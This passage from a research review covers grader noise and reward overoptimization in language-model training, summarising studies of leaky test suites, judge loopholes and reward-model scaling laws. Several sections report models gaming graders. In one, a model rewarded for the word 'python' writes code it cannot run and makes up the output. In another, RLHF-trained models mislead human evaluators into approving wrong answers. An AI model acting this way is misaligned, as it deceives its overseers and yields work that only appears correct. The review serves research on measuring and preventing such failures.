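This is probably because real models don't learn each question separately. If the grader is inverted on a random selection of questions, the model can't distinguish them from the others, and its general skill at maths improves because the average J is positive. If the grader is instead inverted on a recognisable kind of question, such as geometry, the model can learn to answer only that kind wrongly. As with fixed labels, the harm depends on whether the model can predict the errors.

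A developer can look for such a split by measuring J separately for each kind of prompt. With 100 answers known to be correct and 100 known to be wrong, the standard error of J is at most about 0.07. That is small enough to detect an inverted grader easily, but only on the kinds of prompt the developer thinks to check.

### Why other studies find noise destructive

Several studies dispute that this kind of training tolerates noise. In the most direct challenge, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors slowed learning without much effect on final accuracy, as the theory predicts. They then made the grader pass any answer that contained a particular word. Final accuracy was 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

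The words had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct working, while one rewarded for "python" wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depends mainly on how often the model already shows the rewarded behaviour and on whether answers with that behaviour are better or worse than average.

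The grader's initial error rate predicts little of this. In another test, the grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. When it accepted them on only one side, its error rate fell, but training produced worse models. The theory of Rad and colleagues still holds for random errors, whose rates stay fixed. But a model can learn to trigger a systematic error, so J can start near 1 and fall during training.

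Systematic false rejections are less dangerous. When the grader rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But if the grader rejected every answer on a subject, the model still couldn't learn that subject.

Gupta and Joshi show that differences in the noise or the training method explain most of the other disagreements.

- **Wrong answer keys.** Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. This cost 1.5 percentage points across five maths tests when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors follow the model's own habits, so they don't behave like random flips.
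- **Penalties and limited training.** El Mansouri and colleagues used independent random flips and still lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, under which the theory predicts a lasting loss. They also left out clipping, a limit on how far each update can move the model. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.
- **Judges that are fairly accurate.** In one study, language-model judges with up to 81% accuracy made the trained model worse than it was at the start, while judges with at least 92% improved it. Random errors at 81% accuracy would leave J well above zero, so these judges' mistakes were probably systematic.

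Two results don't fit so easily. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Random rewards, with J = 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the gain comes from the training algorithm, from test questions in the model's pretraining data, or from the strength of the model. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so unusual behaviour in that family could distort the literature.

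### Test suites that leak

Researchers chose the errors in most of these experiments, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python tasks. Its original tests, about three per task, accept some wrong programs. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained copies of the same model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding some copies with the original tests and others with the added ones. Zhang registered the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data, then repeated the experiment with two more model families.

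In the main experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the stricter tests did. On new tasks, the models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval: −0.42 to 0.74). The extra reward was therefore mostly measurement error, and the effect on ability was small or absent.

| Model family | False passes during training | Share of false passes that were real bugs |
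|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Flat | 48% |
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion | Declining | 45% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Flat | 63% |

A false pass here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the added ones. Not all of these programs are wrong, because some of the added tests are defective or use invalid inputs. Zhang classified all 2,821 false passes in the Qwen runs. The estimated share with real bugs fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as the rules for excluding faulty tests improved. The final estimate has a wide uncertainty interval, from 36% to 61%, because the false passes cluster on a few tasks. The classification wasn't part of the registered predictions, and it was least thorough for Llama.

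Close to half of the leaked reward in the Qwen runs therefore went to programs with real bugs, but training didn't make false passes more common. New 800-step runs in the other two families showed no increase either, although there were too few Llama runs to rule out a moderate one. Zhang notes that a suite like this has a positive J on average, and that the theory predicts no amplification in that case.

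That average doesn't show what happens on individual tasks. The theory assumes that the grader errs independently on each attempt, but a leaky test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so that program counts as a correct answer in training. When several answers count as correct, the equations of Rad and colleagues predict that the one most common at the start eventually displaces the others. A program with a common bug could therefore displace the correct ones on its task. The Qwen runs showed neither this nor the disappearance of false passes, perhaps because they were short.

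The leaks also differ from the trigger words because many of them suited only one task, whereas a habit such as writing fake Python output can earn rewards on every problem. Zhang also found that the untrained models produced most of the same wrong outputs, and saw no sign of programs written to cheat the tests. There may be more to exploit with larger models and longer tasks.

A check that takes little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would produce many false passes. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the added ones. In the Qwen runs, this score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. On tasks that the check flagged, 46% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2% on the others. The 18 worst tasks accounted for about half of all false passes,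 so repairing their test suites would remove much of the problem.

### Judging safety research

Some work has no test suite. For example, AI developers would like models to help with safety research, which requires judging whether a proposed project is worth doing. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton measured in *TASTE* how well models predict experienced researchers' preferences between two proposals. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60% of 92 pairs. All the other leading models tested were statistically indistinguishable from chance, with scores as low as 41%.

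For a choice between two options, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so J is about 0.2 for the best model and 0.54 for people. But 92 pairs are too few to measure J well. The 95% interval for the best model runs from about 50% to 70% accuracy, or from 0 to 0.4 in J. For most of the other models, we can't even tell from the data whether J is positive or negative, which determines whether training on their judgments would help or harm.

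The human ratings used as the standard are uncertain too. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them, spending about ten minutes on each, including discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other on just 53% of pairs. If they were equally reliable and made independent errors, each would have been right about 62% of the time. The 77% applies to unusually clear cases, and it measures agreement with other researchers, who may share mistakes about which research will matter.

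The models' errors also look partly systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A developer can reduce that error by averaging over both orders, as Baig and colleagues did. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. Training with such a model as the grader could reward proposals that answer the question closely over ones that would make better research.

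## When the model chooses what gets judged

In phase retrieval, the sensing vectors are drawn at random, so they are independent of the errors in the labels. Most of the recovery results so far depend on some form of this independence. In reinforcement learning, the grader judges the model's own outputs. An output can score highly because it is good or because the grader overrates it, and training favours both kinds. So a grader can be unbiased on ordinary outputs and still overrate the ones that training selects. Rad and colleagues note that a grader's error rates can drift as the model changes, and this selection is one reason.

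### The best of 100 outputs

Suppose a grader scores each output as its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer samples 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). The highest of 100 standard Gaussian draws averages 2.51, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Quality and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of that on average. The winner's true quality is about 1.8, and the grader overrates it by the same amount. A perfect grader would have picked an output with a quality of about 2.5.

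If the grader makes a new error each time it scores an output, the developer can detect the problem by scoring the winner again, because the second score averages only 1.8. Scoring every output twice and choosing the one with the highest average raises the winner's quality to about 2.0. Neither method works with a reward model that always gives the same text the same score.

With Gaussian errors, sampling more outputs still produces a better winner. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail when the errors have a heavy tail, so that extreme values are not very rare. As the threshold t rises, the average quality of the outputs that score above t returns to the average of all outputs if:

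1. quality and error are independent;
2. quality has a finite mean;
3. the error is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as a single error does;
4. t^p·P(quality > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero for some p above 1, so that extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error.

The result also applies to best-of-n sampling. The winner is a random draw from the outputs that would score above the runner-up, and the runner-up's score keeps rising as n grows. The table compares Gaussian errors with errors from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1.

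| Outputs sampled | Winner's quality, Gaussian errors | Winner's quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With 10,000 outputs and heavy-tailed errors, the top output scores about 17. A score that high is much more likely to come from a very large error than from exceptional quality, and an output with such an error is usually of ordinary quality.

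Light tails aren't enough without independence. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the grader is exact on outputs with a quality above 1 or below −1 and makes Gaussian errors with variance 4 on those in between. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores come almost entirely from the mediocre outputs, so the winner's quality approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the highest scores come from outputs near the top of the mediocre range.)

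### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) carried out the first scaling study of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

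They measured how far the language model had moved by its KL divergence from the original, the average log-ratio of the new probability of an output to the old one. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

α is the size of the initial gain, and β is how fast the proxy's errors undo it. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which resembles a detectability threshold.

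Independent Gaussian errors can't explain the fall, because half of any gain in score would then be a real gain in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. Heavy-tailed errors could also cause it, but Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails. They suspect that error and quality are dependent, so that the features that earn undeserved reward also make outputs worse.

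Later work finds the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains models with a language-model judge that checks each answer against a list of criteria, and periodically measures quality with a judge that costs 20 times as much. On difficult health questions, the gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29% to as much as 44%. On research questions, the more expensive judge's score fell 22 points from its peak, a drop that a constant bias in the training judge would not cause.

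The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model trained by reinforcement learning. It warns against pooling such figures with those for other kinds of reward hacking.

These comparisons depend on the reference judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the unanimous verdict of three leading models from different companies. If those models share errors with the training judge, the measured gap is too small. Gao and colleagues also don't measure the difference between what raters approve and what they want. They say their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can. None of the mathematical models discussed here would cover a student with aims of its own, because a planted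 signal does not react to being measured.

### Which errors a model finds first

A grader's error has no effect on training unless the model produces outputs that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define the "exposure" of a flaw as the number of rewarded outputs it produces per training step:

exposure = outputs per step × how often the model writes the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

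The runs used 256 outputs per step. A pattern that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that the model writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so training should find the first pattern sooner.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven judges. They first taught the model to produce 14 patterns, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:", at controlled rates. The model then exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six. Later, a pattern that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced it.

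A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, and one with 93.3% accuracy in one of three. It exploited judges only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only rewarded one in its group and so gets a large advantage.

A developer can estimate exposure before training by sampling the model's outputs and testing the judge on them. The experiment had to make the patterns artificially common, though, because otherwise the model almost never produced one and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. In Zhang's leaky test suites, false passes were naturally common from the start, but they didn't increase.

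### Outputs that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong outputs more convincing to people. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The team trained the first with reward models and the second with the two easiest tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The training barely changed how often the models' outputs were correct.

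| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people misjudged 58.5% of its answers, which is worse than chance. Its programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. Training the model on true correctness misled people far less.

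In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later ICLR Blogposts article, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how far these results generalize. They found that the reward models never received the story, and that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable for the model. When they reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The original team replies, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that such truncation is common and that hiding the story simulates raters without time to check it.

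Hiding the story from the grader is a fair model of weak oversight, but hiding it from the student is not, because the student is supposed to know more than its supervisor. The experiment shows that people can become worse at judging a model's outputs after the model is trained, but it is weaker evidence about a student that could have earned approval by being right.

### Fresh judgments on current outputs

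A common remedy is to collect new judgments on the model's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter language model, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a gold reward model of seven billion. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained. The best method kept all the earlier judgments and restarted the language model from its original version each round. When they instead continued training an overoptimized model, it often failed to recover.

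Gao and colleagues' formula gives a theoretical reason for the improvement. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score rises by

βd·log k.

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances are additive. The remedy reduces the loss from unfamiliar outputs, but it doesn't change α, so the ordinary selection of errors in the best-of-100 example remains. New judgments from the same raters also repeat any systematic error those raters share.

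### Limits on how far the model moves

A developer can also stop training early or penalize KL divergence from the initial model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the benefit. If output quality is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a model within K nats of the original that learns from M comparisons gains at most

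σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given output is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, so the second term limits how good the best relevant one can be. With p = 0.1 and no limit on K, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling only from 3.3σ to 4.9σ. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score rose roughly as √log M. The result suggests letting K grow with log(pM), since moving further risks optimizing the proxy's errors. It treats each output's quality as independent of the others, so unlike in a single-index model, a comparison provides no information about outputs outside it.

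By the same argument, under the Gaussian assumption, no model within K nats can lower average quality by more than σ√(2K). For the divergence of best-of-100 sampling, this limit is about 2.7σ.

But a KL limit doesn't guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores have a heavy upper tail, a model can reach any average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence. Suppose scores have the heavy-tailed errors in the table above, and a model shifts 1% of its outputs to ones that score above 1,000. Its average score rises by about 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.17 nats and its average quality hardly changes. With Gaussian errors, the same divergence would allow the average score to rise by at most 0.8, and half of that rise would reflect better quality. A KL limit also doesn't limit the damage if quality has a heavy lower tail, because a small shift toward rare disasters can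 then do great harm.

### Choosing what to ask

Learning can work with measurements that aren't random, and an overseer who chooses them well can learn more from the same number of judgments. Aouad and colleagues assume that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the outputs' quality, but even then it matters which pairs are compared. Suppose a developer can collect 4,950 error-free comparisons and every output is relevant.

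| Use of the 4,950 comparisons | Quality of the output chosen |
|---|---|
| Compare 4,950 separate pairs and pick any pair's winner | 0.56σ |
| Compare every pair among 100 outputs and pick the best | 2.5σ |
| Run a knockout tournament among 4,951 outputs | 3.7σ |

Aouad and colleagues use the second design to show that their limit is nearly attainable, and they prove that it also works with Bradley–Terry noise. The knockout is adaptive, since each round depends on earlier verdicts. Their theory doesn't cover adaptive collection, which they leave for future work. With noisy verdicts, a knockout can also eliminate the best output early.

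Adaptive questions can also help locate a hidden direction. If a developer has narrowed it to a 180-degree range in a known plane, ten correct answers to questions that each halve the range reduce it to 0.2 degrees, compared with an average of about 30 degrees for ten random questions. If raters are right 60% of the time on every question, about 160 independent verdicts per question give roughly 95% confidence of getting all ten right. But the later questions are very close calls, on which Bradley–Terry raters are almost guessing, so much of the advantage could disappear with real people.

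The best questions therefore depend on where the raters are reliable as well as what the developer still needs to know. UK AISI lists a related open problem, which is to work out what questions people should ask a stronger model to find out whether its answers are right.
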